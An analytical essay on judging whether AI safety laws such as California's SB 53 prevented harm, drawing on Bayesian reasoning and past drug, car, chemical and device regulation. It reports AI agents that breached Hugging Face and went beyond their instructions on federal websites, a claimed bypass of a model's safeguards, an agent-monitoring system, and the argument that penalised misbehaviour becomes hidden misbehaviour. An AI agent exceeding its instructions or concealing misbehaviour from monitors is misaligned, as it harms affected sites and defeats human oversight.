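The likelihood ratio is the weak point, because nobody knows how often companies write such documents. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) shows how much the conclusion can depend on this ratio. In its example, a researcher has 12 pieces of evidence about why a democracy collapsed. Nine of them, including an incriminating memo, favour one explanation, and three favour its rival. If the researcher weights the memo at 50 to 1 and everything else at 5 to 1, the combined ratio is 156,250. A more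 cautious colleague uses 2 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and gets about 15. If the explanation had a probability of 0.2 before the evidence, the first ratio raises it to nearly 1 and the second to 0.79.

López and colleagues propose counting the pieces of evidence on each side instead of judging the strength of each. They assume that if an explanation is right, more than half of all the evidence that researchers could have found would favour it. Nine pieces for an explanation and three against then give a likelihood ratio between 2.7 and 20.7, depending on how much benefit of the doubt researchers give the rival explanation. If the explanation's probability was 0.2 at the start, it rises to between 0.41 and 0.84.

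That range better reflects what 12 documents can establish, but counting documents is risky when they come from a company with an interest in the answer. The method treats each piece of evidence as independent, but ten emails that repeat one lawyer's advice are only one piece. A company could also raise the count by mentioning the law more often.

### What would count as evidence, from strong to weak

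The best single piece of evidence that an AI obligation changed what a company did would be a dated record of its decision to delay or change a release, citing the legal duty. The record would be especially convincing if managers wrote it before they knew the outcome and included what they would otherwise have done. Even so, a company might cite the law to look law-abiding, and a duty cited sincerely may still have made no difference. If the company's own policy also prohibited the release, the company would have delayed it without the law.

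In the next kind of case, a required test finds a flaw, the company fixes it, and researchers then exploit it in a copy of the unrepaired system. This is good evidence that there was something to prevent. A sceptic could reply that the company would have run the test without the rule, or that no criminal would have found the flaw before a new model replaced the old one. Experts who already know where to look can exploit a flaw much more easily than an attacker who has to find it first.

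A strong case that a law prevented an attack needs evidence that the law led the company to repair the flaw and evidence that someone would otherwise have exploited it. Suppose there is a 71% chance that the law caused the repair, and a 30% chance that someone would have exploited the flaw if it had been left unrepaired. The probability that the law prevented an attack is then only about 21%.

A required report from one company could also lead another to fix the same fault. A sceptic would ask whether the second company learned of the fault from the report or from the news, and whether its engineers were already working on it. The nearest real case is the breach of Hugging Face, after which other developers disclosed similar behaviour by their own agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the breach had started a broader change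 in how AI laboratories think about safety as they build larger models. But OpenAI had announced the breach, and California had not required a report, so the announcement could explain everything that followed. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list competing developers.

The weakest evidence is a company's own count of the misuse it has blocked. Suppose a company blocks 10,000 requests in a year under a rule that requires safeguards. If 80% of the requests were harmless, 2,000 remain. If each person tried ten times, those requests came from 200 people. Half of them might have switched to another company's model, and nine in ten of the rest might have failed even with the AI's help, which leaves ten attacks prevented. If the company would have installed the same safeguards without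 the rule, the rule itself prevented none of them.

A substantial share of blocked requests can be harmless. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had complained that the model's safeguards were too broad. A company that blocks more harmless requests will report more blocks, so the count could rise while protection stays the same.

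### What changed when the laws arrived

Every kind of evidence above is open to the objection that the company would have done the same without the rule, and that objection is strong for frontier AI. Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published one by the time of the review. A law could therefore make the most difference at the companies that had promised a policy but not published it, if their models were large enough for the law to cover.

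Legislators also tended to pass the rules that required the least change. The Washington think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resemble industry practice had become law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the companies covered by California's SB 53 were "basically already doing these things".

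OpenAI, for example, has described its practices both before and after the laws. It says that it has tested its models before release for years, and that its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, dates from 2023. In May 2026, it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI 2026). It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. An investigator who compared OpenAI's practices before and after the laws would find the new document but might not find any new tests.

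The more important change may be that large developers now have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, whereas previously a company could ignore or drop a commitment and face only criticism. To show that this duty matters, an investigator would look for evidence that the law led managers to reject a proposal to weaken a safeguard. Companies have little reason to publish such evidence, since it would reveal that someone had wanted to weaken the safeguard.

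### Releases that companies delayed, limited or altered

Companies changed their plans for safety reasons several times in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | What the company did | Stated reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | Tests could not rule out that it would help people make weapons | Voluntary commitment |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download | It wanted more safety tests | Company's choice |
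| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected institutions | They needed time to prepare for wider release | Company's choice |
| June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government restricted access to them | Legal order |
| June 2026 | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | The government asked it to | Request under a voluntary scheme |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | An incident, and its own safety framework | Voluntary commitment |
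| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training again | It needed additional safeguards | Company's choice |

None of the reasons the companies gave is a duty under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. No company cited liability or reputation either, but that is weak evidence about the companies' motives, because few would announce that they had delayed a product for fear of being sued.

The two cases from 2025 happened before SB 53 became law, so they are the best indication of what developers do without it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which Tom's Hardware attributes to security concerns, looks much like them. If a company now delays a model for more testing, an investigator should start by assuming that it might well have done so in 2025 too.

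The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a legal order changing a company's behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all customers. The company objected publicly, so it would not have done this voluntarily.

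The evidence that the order prevented any harm is much weaker. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration the company had seen identified only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in calling the order unnecessary, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have no government account to compare with the company's. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order was also an export control, so we can learn little from it about rules that require testing or reporting.

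GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. The executive order behind the request set up a voluntary scheme, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor receive a compulsory order, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

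OpenAI's framework does not seem to explain the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had not crossed the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The limit therefore probably resulted from the government's request. This does not show that the request prevented an attack. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

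### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold, but did not mention any law.

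The pause has other possible explanations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. A company in that position might pause to reassure investors, although it would also have a reason to avoid delaying its products. OpenAI may also have paused because of the law. Its document for California applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, so managers could have worried that continuing would break a binding commitment.

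Anthropic was also subject to SB 53 and preparing for a listing, but it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Neither the law nor the listing alone can therefore explain why only OpenAI stopped, but the breach can, because OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

OpenAI's silence about the law is also weak evidence that the law didn't make the difference. Suppose an investigator starts with a probability of 0.2 that an AI law made the difference. The investigator thinks a company would leave the law out of such a statement 60% of the time if the law had mattered, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. The silence then lowers the probability to 0.14. Internal records could change it far more in either direction.

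The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to pause again. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, so fear of new rules is a plausible motive for the pause. But President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which made a federal crackdown look unlikely.

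The incidents on federal websites took place over the summer, and some may have happened before the new safeguards were ready, so the second pause doesn't prove that the first one failed. To judge the first pause, an investigator would need the date of each incident and of each change to the safeguards.

Some of those changes could produce better evidence in future. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that sends the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A record of such an alert and the actions the agent had already taken could be good evidence that the pause stopped an incident. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Devoting that much computing power to it makes it unlikely that the system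 is only for show, but does not establish that a law led OpenAI to adopt it.

### Records that the state laws do not require

California, New York and Illinois laws require AI developers to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that these laws do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could file its report on time and have no evidence left for an investigator to examine a year later.

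According to TASO's *Process tracing briefing* for evaluators, missing evidence lowers the highest probability that an explanation can reach. It also makes a failed search less informative. Suppose the company in the example above deletes many old documents. An investigator would find a memo citing the law 50% of the time if the law made the difference, and 5% of the time if it didn't. Finding the memo would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.71, but failing to find it would lower the probability only to 0.12. If the company kept nearly everything, the two chances might be 90% and 9%. Finding the memo would still raise the probability to 0.71, but a failed search would lower it to about 0.03. Better records would therefore help sceptics of the law as much as its supporters.

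Showing that a rule stopped an incident can also depend on how long companies keep records. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and said that this had real downsides with customers. But the activity of OpenAI's agents at RubyGems in May became public only in September, by which time a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left from May.

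Customers' privacy is a good reason not to keep everything they type, but a much weaker reason to delete test results, drafts of release decisions or the unrepaired version of a model, which reveal far less about customers. Companies may also want to delete these records because an unrepaired model is dangerous if stolen, and a frank memo about a known flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. Even if a company keeps the memo that cites the legal duty, investigators usually cannot demand to see it if it is confidential advice from a lawyer.

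The omission matters particularly in California, because legislators intended SB 53 to generate evidence for later policies. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues write that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That information would help investigators understand failures, but they would learn little from it about successes, because a company that finds a dangerous flaw, delays the release and repairs it has no incident to report.

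## Subtracting the harm a rule moves, hides or causes

Even when company records prove that a rule stopped an incident, the rule may have moved harm elsewhere or caused new harm. Evaluators usually count only the harm that a rule targets, so they need a second step:

net effect = harm averted − harm displaced − harm caused

A rule can displace harm to other products or places, and it can cause new harm, such as the death of a patient who was waiting for a treatment that the rule delayed. Both are offsets, to be subtracted from the harm the rule averted. In the prescription example, the rule averted 216 injuries from the tools it covers. Suppose some doctors switched to untested general chatbots, which led to 60 extra injuries, and the required tests delayed a better tool that would have prevented another 40. The net effect would be 116 injuries averted.

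Hidden harm is missing from the count, so it inflates the rule's estimated benefit by exactly the amount concealed. If companies concealed 50 of the 784 injuries that occurred under the rule, officials would record 734. They would then estimate the averted harm at 266 instead of 216, and the net effect at 166 instead of 116. A wider search can find displaced harm, because it leaves records somewhere, but it may not find harm that companies concealed.

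Penalising observed misbehaviour can favour misbehaviour that goes undetected, as Hochberg (2026) argues about AI training in *Fixed or just hidden?*. An evaluator should therefore count a fall in flagged cases as averted harm only if a separate measure that triggers no penalty also falls.

### Medicines that arrive late or never

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over clinical trials. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted the drugs with a new chemical formula that reached the American market. The average fell from 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

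Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation assumes that companies introduce more new drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and fewer when they have already introduced many. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies actually introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

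Fifteen annual figures are a weak basis for an eight-year projection, and researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries. A comparison with Britain helps test the second possibility, because a shortage of discoveries would have affected British patients too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This ratio fell by 54%, close to the 61% fall in the American figures alone. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the law's effect, because firms sometimes abandoned a drug for both markets when American approval cost too much.

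Having fewer new drugs harms patients only if some of the missing drugs would have worked. Peltzman used sales to estimate what new drugs were worth to patients, and concluded that the lost benefits of effective drugs greatly exceeded the money saved on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. But Congress had acted partly out of concern that promotion was misleading doctors. If it was, sales are a poor measure of a drug's value. Peltzman therefore repeated the calculation using experts' evaluations of the drugs, and reached the same conclusion.

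The estimate was controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and the political scientist David Seidman wrote that policymakers gave such attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation an "exceedingly chilly reception". He also noted that the balance depends on values that people may not share.

The 5–10% is not a full net effect either, because the paper leaves out any injuries that stricter trials prevented. Supporters of the 1962 law can't count the thalidomide cases among those injuries, since the FDA kept that drug off the market under the earlier law. Peltzman has strong evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that it left patients worse off overall.

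### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Estimates of the lives that car technology saved usually assume that people drive the same way in a safer car. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had taken more risks since federal safety standards began. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate the death rate without the standards and said the assistant found no benefit when comparing it with the actual rate. Peltzman thought that drivers had become more reckless and crashed more often because seat belts made crashes less dangerous for them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarised Peltzman's claim as being that extra deaths outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

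The chance of dying in a car is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in that crash. If a belt lowers the second by 45% and belted drivers have 10% more crashes, the overall reduction is:

1 − (1.10 × 0.55) = 0.395

The belt still reduces the driver's risk by about 40%. Belted drivers would need to have 82% more crashes to cancel that benefit, which is hard to believe. Pedestrians are in a worse position because the belt doesn't protect them from any extra crashes.

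Other researchers soon questioned Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found that they were too unstable for prediction and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident records. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting, as Peltzman had, but concluded that the engineering benefits of the safety devices "appear to swamp" it.

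These studies mostly used totals for whole populations, which can't show whether the people who bought safer cars were the ones who changed their driving. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an air bag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices. After adjusting for this, they found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

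The study did not measure anyone's speed, however, and its sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Between 12% and 32% of the cars had air bags, so if air bags had no effect, only three or four of those accidents would have involved a car with them. Early engineering estimates were that air bags would prevent 20% of injuries, which here means less than one accident, too few for the study to detect. Its result for collisions is more informative because the sample contained more than 600 of them.

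Two studies looked more directly at what drivers did. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers are paid to drive fast, so commuters probably offset less. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes ordinary drivers who started speeding when a steering system helped them stay in their lane, which cancelled the system's safety benefit. When the researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, the drivers settled at around the limit, which suggests that a better design can sometimes remove the offset.

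Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that crash tests and police reports cannot measure this offset because they cover only what happens once there is a crash. NHTSA's comparison of side-impact deaths with pedestrian and cyclist deaths cannot measure it either, because bolder driving would raise both and the extra danger would cancel out. Maheshri and Winston warn that similar methods could exaggerate the benefits of self-driving features. But they also cite credible evidence that even simple versions of these features reduce accidents and deaths, which could not happen if drivers always offset the whole benefit. The offset is most likely partial, and its size probably depends on how much a driver notices the device.

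### Safety caps and careless parents

In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi claimed that child-resistant caps had caused a similar offset. He found that after the United States began to require the caps in the early 1970s, there was no downward shift in poisonings from the products they covered, and poisonings from related products without them increased. He attributed this partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents left the caps off bottles and became less careful with other medicines. He acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

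The CDC, the US public health agency, gives very different figures. Poison centres reported 65% fewer cases of young children swallowing aspirin and its substitutes after the packaging law, and deaths among children under five fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Both accounts could be right if poisonings were already falling before the caps arrived, because Viscusi looked for a shift in the rate, while the CDC compared earlier and later years. Rodgers's later estimate of about 460 deaths prevented is better evidence than either, because it allowed for other changes.

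The caps could also have caused poisonings from other products. The CDC estimated that emergency visits by young children who had swallowed unregulated products rose from 51,000 to 56,000, but the rate rose only from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000 children. If the caps caused the entire increase in the rate, they caused about 1,700 visits a year. The number could be higher if the rate would otherwise have fallen, but the figures give little evidence of a large spillover.

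Adults do often bypass the packaging. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, questioned 4,496 callers to five American poison centres in 2017. In 51.5% of the cases with prescription drugs, someone had taken the pills out of their original packaging before the child found them. People who had moved pills to another container had usually used a pill organiser, most often to help them remember to take the pills or to make the pills easier to carry. Others had dropped pills or left them out. None of these reasons suggests that parents became less careful because they trusted the caps.

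*Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review of child poisonings, reports that more than half of cases involve medicines and other substances in compliant child-resistant packs. The share can be this high even if the packs work. If 90% of medicines come in packs that halve the risk, 82% of poisonings will still involve those packs.

### The warning on antidepressants

In 2004, the FDA decided to put its strongest warning on antidepressants for people under 18, and it later extended the warning to young adults. Its analysis of short trials had found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common among young patients on the drugs as among those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). The FDA wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely. Critics believe the warning instead frightened doctors and families away from treatment, and that more young people died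 as a result.

Stephen Soumerai and colleagues identified 34 studies for their review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), and 11 met their standards for research design. According to Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, the review linked the warnings to less mental health care, more poisonings with psychiatric drugs and more suicides. Soumerai told Healio, in *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024), that visits to doctors for depression had fallen by a third among 11 million adolescents.

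*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) had earlier defended the warning and criticised the research that attributed suicides to it. Some of that research compares total prescriptions with total suicides. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* rejects the best-known example, a study by Gibbons and colleagues of a 22% fall in prescriptions. National totals cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. In a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praised its defence of the warning but noted that the available data were mostly correlational. Goodman had chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning, so he was not neutral.

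The 11 studies in the later review are stronger evidence than national totals, but they aren't independent, because they all concern the same few warnings. Anything else that changed for American teenagers at about that time could affect most of them. The fall in care is better supported than the claim about suicides, because doctor visits are common enough to measure well, whereas youth suicides are much rarer and have many other causes.

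Even reliable figures for both effects would be hard to combine. The trials measured suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and none of the young patients in them died by suicide, but the harm the warning allegedly caused includes deaths. To subtract one harm from the other, an evaluator would need to know how often the episodes the warning prevented would have led to a death.

### Replacing one chemical with another

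If a rule restricts a single chemical, manufacturers may switch to a closely related one. The EU has restricted bisphenol A in till receipts since 2020 because of its effects on reproduction. Some manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S, which the EU identified in 2023 as toxic to reproduction. An evaluator who measured only bisphenol A would overstate how much harm the rule prevented.

Suppose a chemical causes 1,000 illnesses a year until a rule bans it. If manufacturers replace 80% of it with a substance that is 70% as harmful, and the rest with something harmless, the substitute causes 560 illnesses a year, so the rule prevents 440 rather than 1,000.

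The substitute may also cause a different kind of harm. Under the Montreal Protocol, many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. Someone who studied only the ozone layer would miss this harm.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

If rules can cause harm, relaxing one might make products safer. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers studied established types of medical device that the FDA moved to a less strict class. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before approval. Most Class II devices need only be similar enough to an existing device, and makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. Rogers compared the reclassified devices with similar ones that moved later or not at all.

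Serious adverse events did not change consistently for the 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, although hospitalisations may have risen. Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% relative to the comparison groups for the types that moved from Class II to Class I.

Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection against lawsuits, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which cannot easily escape damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such protection to lose, and safety did not change.

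Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, suggested a simpler explanation for the results in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database of adverse events began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and many devices moved to Class I around that time. If the new sources added more reports for the comparison devices than for the deregulated ones, the deregulated devices would appear to have become safer.

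For the 15 device types with suitable data, Rogers found a similar improvement after dividing events by the number of medical procedures. This adjusts for how often doctors used the devices, but not for changes in who reported problems. Rogers also cites the 2015 result as evidence against a reporting error. But the database had stopped adding these sources long before 2015, so we would also expect no change that year if Fiedler's explanation is right. The evidence suggests that lighter rules did not make these devices much more dangerous, but a 61–71% improvement is less certain.

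The result applies to a narrow group of products, because the FDA chose devices with relatively low risks. Rogers estimates that moving devices from Class III to Class II made them safer only if they had been around for more than about 30 years, and moving them from Class II to Class I only if they had been around for more than 63. This is compatible with the earlier finding that new high-risk devices had more alerts and recalls if they were approved first in Europe, where the rules were weaker. Frontier AI models are replaced within months, so the study doesn't support lighter rules on them, but it does give legislators a reason to be careful about letting compliance with an AI rule protect a company from lawsuits.

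### The same offsets for AI rules

Research in other fields shows that some of these offsets are real, but nobody has a reliable estimate of their size for AI safety laws:

| Possible offset | Evidence from other fields | Evidence for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Users move to less regulated models | Manufacturers switched to similar chemicals | Conjecture |
| Development moves elsewhere | Indirect: new drugs became rarer in the US relative to Britain | Conjecture |
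| Useful tools arrive late | New drugs became rarer after 1962 | Delays have happened, but their harm is unmeasured |
| People rely too much on a certificate | Drivers sped up when a steering system helped them | Conjecture |

Suppose a group of AI models causes 100 incidents a year, and a rule halves the number of incidents per use. If everyone keeps using these models, there will be 50 incidents. But if a fifth of use moves to unregulated models that are 1.5 times as dangerous as the original models were before the rule, the regulated models will cause 40 incidents and the unregulated ones 30. The rule will have prevented 30 incidents, but an evaluator who looks only at the regulated models will credit it with 60. If half of all use moved, the rule would prevent no incidents. Criminals have the strongest reason to switch, and they can download some models for free. Evaluators could use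 companies' usage data to find out how many other people switch.

Moving a laboratory abroad does not always let a developer escape a rule. The EU's duties apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. A developer could still keep its model out of Europe, and Europeans would then avoid its risks but also miss its benefits. Offsets can also spread to places without the rule. Peltzman thought the cost of American approval had deprived British patients of some drugs, and an AI developer that sells the same model everywhere might delay it everywhere because of one state's law.

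Delaying a product allows the harm that it would have prevented in that time. If an AI tool for network security would prevent ten break-ins a week, holding it back for three weeks of tests allows 30. The tests are still worthwhile if they find a flaw that would have caused more than 30. However, the same model may also help attackers, so a delay can prevent some break-ins too. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected institutions, which gave them time to prepare before anyone else could use it. A limited release like this may avoid much of the harm from a delay.

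Because of the 18-day restriction on Fable 5, customers lost whatever medical or defensive work they would have done with it and didn't do with other models. Reporting laws such as California's SB 53 should cause much less delay than a system in which a regulator must approve each model.

A certificate can do harm only if people know about it. Few doctors will change how they work because a developer has published a safety framework, but they may check an AI tool less carefully if it has an official certificate. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and doctors catch 80% of them, so 200 reach patients. If a rule halves the errors to 500, but doctors trust the certificate and catch only 60%, 200 still reach patients. Researchers could test for this by giving doctors simulated cases with deliberate errors and telling only half the doctors that the tool had passed an audit.

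## How official benefit estimates fared when they were checked

Governments usually estimate a rule's benefits before anyone can observe the harm it averts or causes. Officials publish this forecast in a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out a proposed rule's expected effects and often compares the rule with alternatives. Researchers have checked some of these forecasts against what happened.

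### From a proposal to a benefit figure

In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Cluster Rule, which limited toxic pollution from pulp and paper mills. Cropper, Fraas and Morgenstern used this rule in a 2017 article to explain how agencies calculate benefits. Analysts forecast how much the mills would pollute with and without the rule. If possible, they then estimate how much the difference would improve air or water quality, how much that would improve health, and what the health gains are worth in money.

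The economist Michael Greenstone observed that agencies prepare impact assessments at "the point when the least is known". Their analysts have to forecast both H0, the harm without the rule, and H1, the harm with it. Someone who repeats the exercise ten years later can measure H1 and has to estimate only H0.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, used a hypothetical example to show how a wrong baseline can distort the result. A regulator expects 100 factories to cut their emissions from 100 units each to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per factory. The rule would remove 7,500 units for $20 million, or about $2,700 per unit. If the factories actually started at 50 units each, the same $20 million would remove only 2,500 units, at $8,000 each, so the regulator's estimate of the total cost would be correct but its estimate of the benefit would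 be three times too high.

### Why so few forecasts are checked

The EPA issued 101 economically significant regulations between 1981 and 1998, and later studies examined only five of them. *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, by Wiener and Ribeiro, cites these figures from the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules for the White House, looked across the whole government for comparisons of estimates with later results. OMB (2005) listed 47 rules from 1975 to 1996, fewer than a tenth of the major rules of that period.

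Agencies told the GAO that they had completed 1,300 reviews of existing rules between 2001 and 2006, but the GAO could not establish how many of these had measured a rule's effects. Agencies kept no record of many reviews. Some typically wrote up a review only if it led them to change the rule, so reviews that found a rule was working well would tend to be missing.

*Quantifying Regulatory Efficacy* (Dudley 2016), presented at an OECD workshop on chemicals, lists working out what would have happened without a rule and measuring how much risk actually fell among the main obstacles to checking its benefits. If nobody recorded workers' exposure to a chemical before a rule, researchers cannot go back and measure it. A rule that covers every factory in the country leaves none for comparison, and some of the illnesses it prevents would have appeared only decades later. Researchers who tried to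 rerun agencies' original calculations also told the GAO that they could not get the models or the data.

Agencies also have little reason to check their estimates. Harrington and colleagues pointed out that such studies use limited resources and may embarrass the agency that pays for them. Companies that opposed a rule lose much of their interest once they have bought the equipment it requires, because repealing the rule would not refund the money. That leaves mostly academics, who choose rules that interest them and for which good data exist. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation.

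### Why a cheap rule can be bad news

The final version of that study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covered 28 rules. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for three. People often cite this result as evidence that companies find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect.

That explanation fits the rules with economic incentives, for which officials consistently overestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution. It fits other rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency OSHA much less well. The agencies' estimates of unit costs for those rules were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than expected largely because the rules achieved less than expected. According to the 1999 version, officials overestimated the reduction in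 pollution or other hazards for nine of the 25 rules and underestimated it for four.

If a fifth of companies ignore a rule, both its total cost and the harm it prevents may fall by a fifth. A low compliance cost for an AI safety law could likewise mean that developers found efficient ways to test their models, that they were already doing the tests, or that they didn't do them.

### Do the errors lean one way?

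OMB compared benefits as well as costs. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it:

| Forecast | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 19 rules | 16 rules |
| Accurate | 18 rules | 12 rules |
| Too low | 2 rules | 12 rules |
| Not checked | 8 rules | 7 rules |

The record on benefits is worse than it looks, because OMB counted 12 of the 18 accurate forecasts as accurate by definition. Those 12 concerned pesticide bans, and a ban removes the pesticide. Among the 26 rules that did not concern pesticides, the forecast was too high for 18, accurate for six and too low for two.

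Some of the errors were very large. Officials overestimated the benefits of OSHA's process safety rule by a factor of ten and those of the third brake light on cars by a factor of eight. For OSHA's rules on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation, the later study found no benefit. But a rule can still be worthwhile even if officials greatly overestimated its benefits. NHTSA overestimated how many lives air bags would save by a factor of three or more, but air bags were still a relatively good investment.

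OMB suggested that agencies produce figures that favour their own plans. Honest analysts could also produce such figures. Suppose an agency considers 20 rules, and its estimates are too high for half of them and too low for the other half. It will tend to adopt the rules that look best, and those are more often the ones it overestimated. Harrington and colleagues described the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in public construction projects.

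The 47 rules are not a representative sample, and the later figures are also estimates. OSHA's benefit forecasts were too high in 11 of the 12 cases anyone checked, but six of the 11 came from a single study, so one flaw in its method could affect all six. Harrington reviewed OMB's comparison in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and found it only slightly less problematic than another report he called "deeply problematic".

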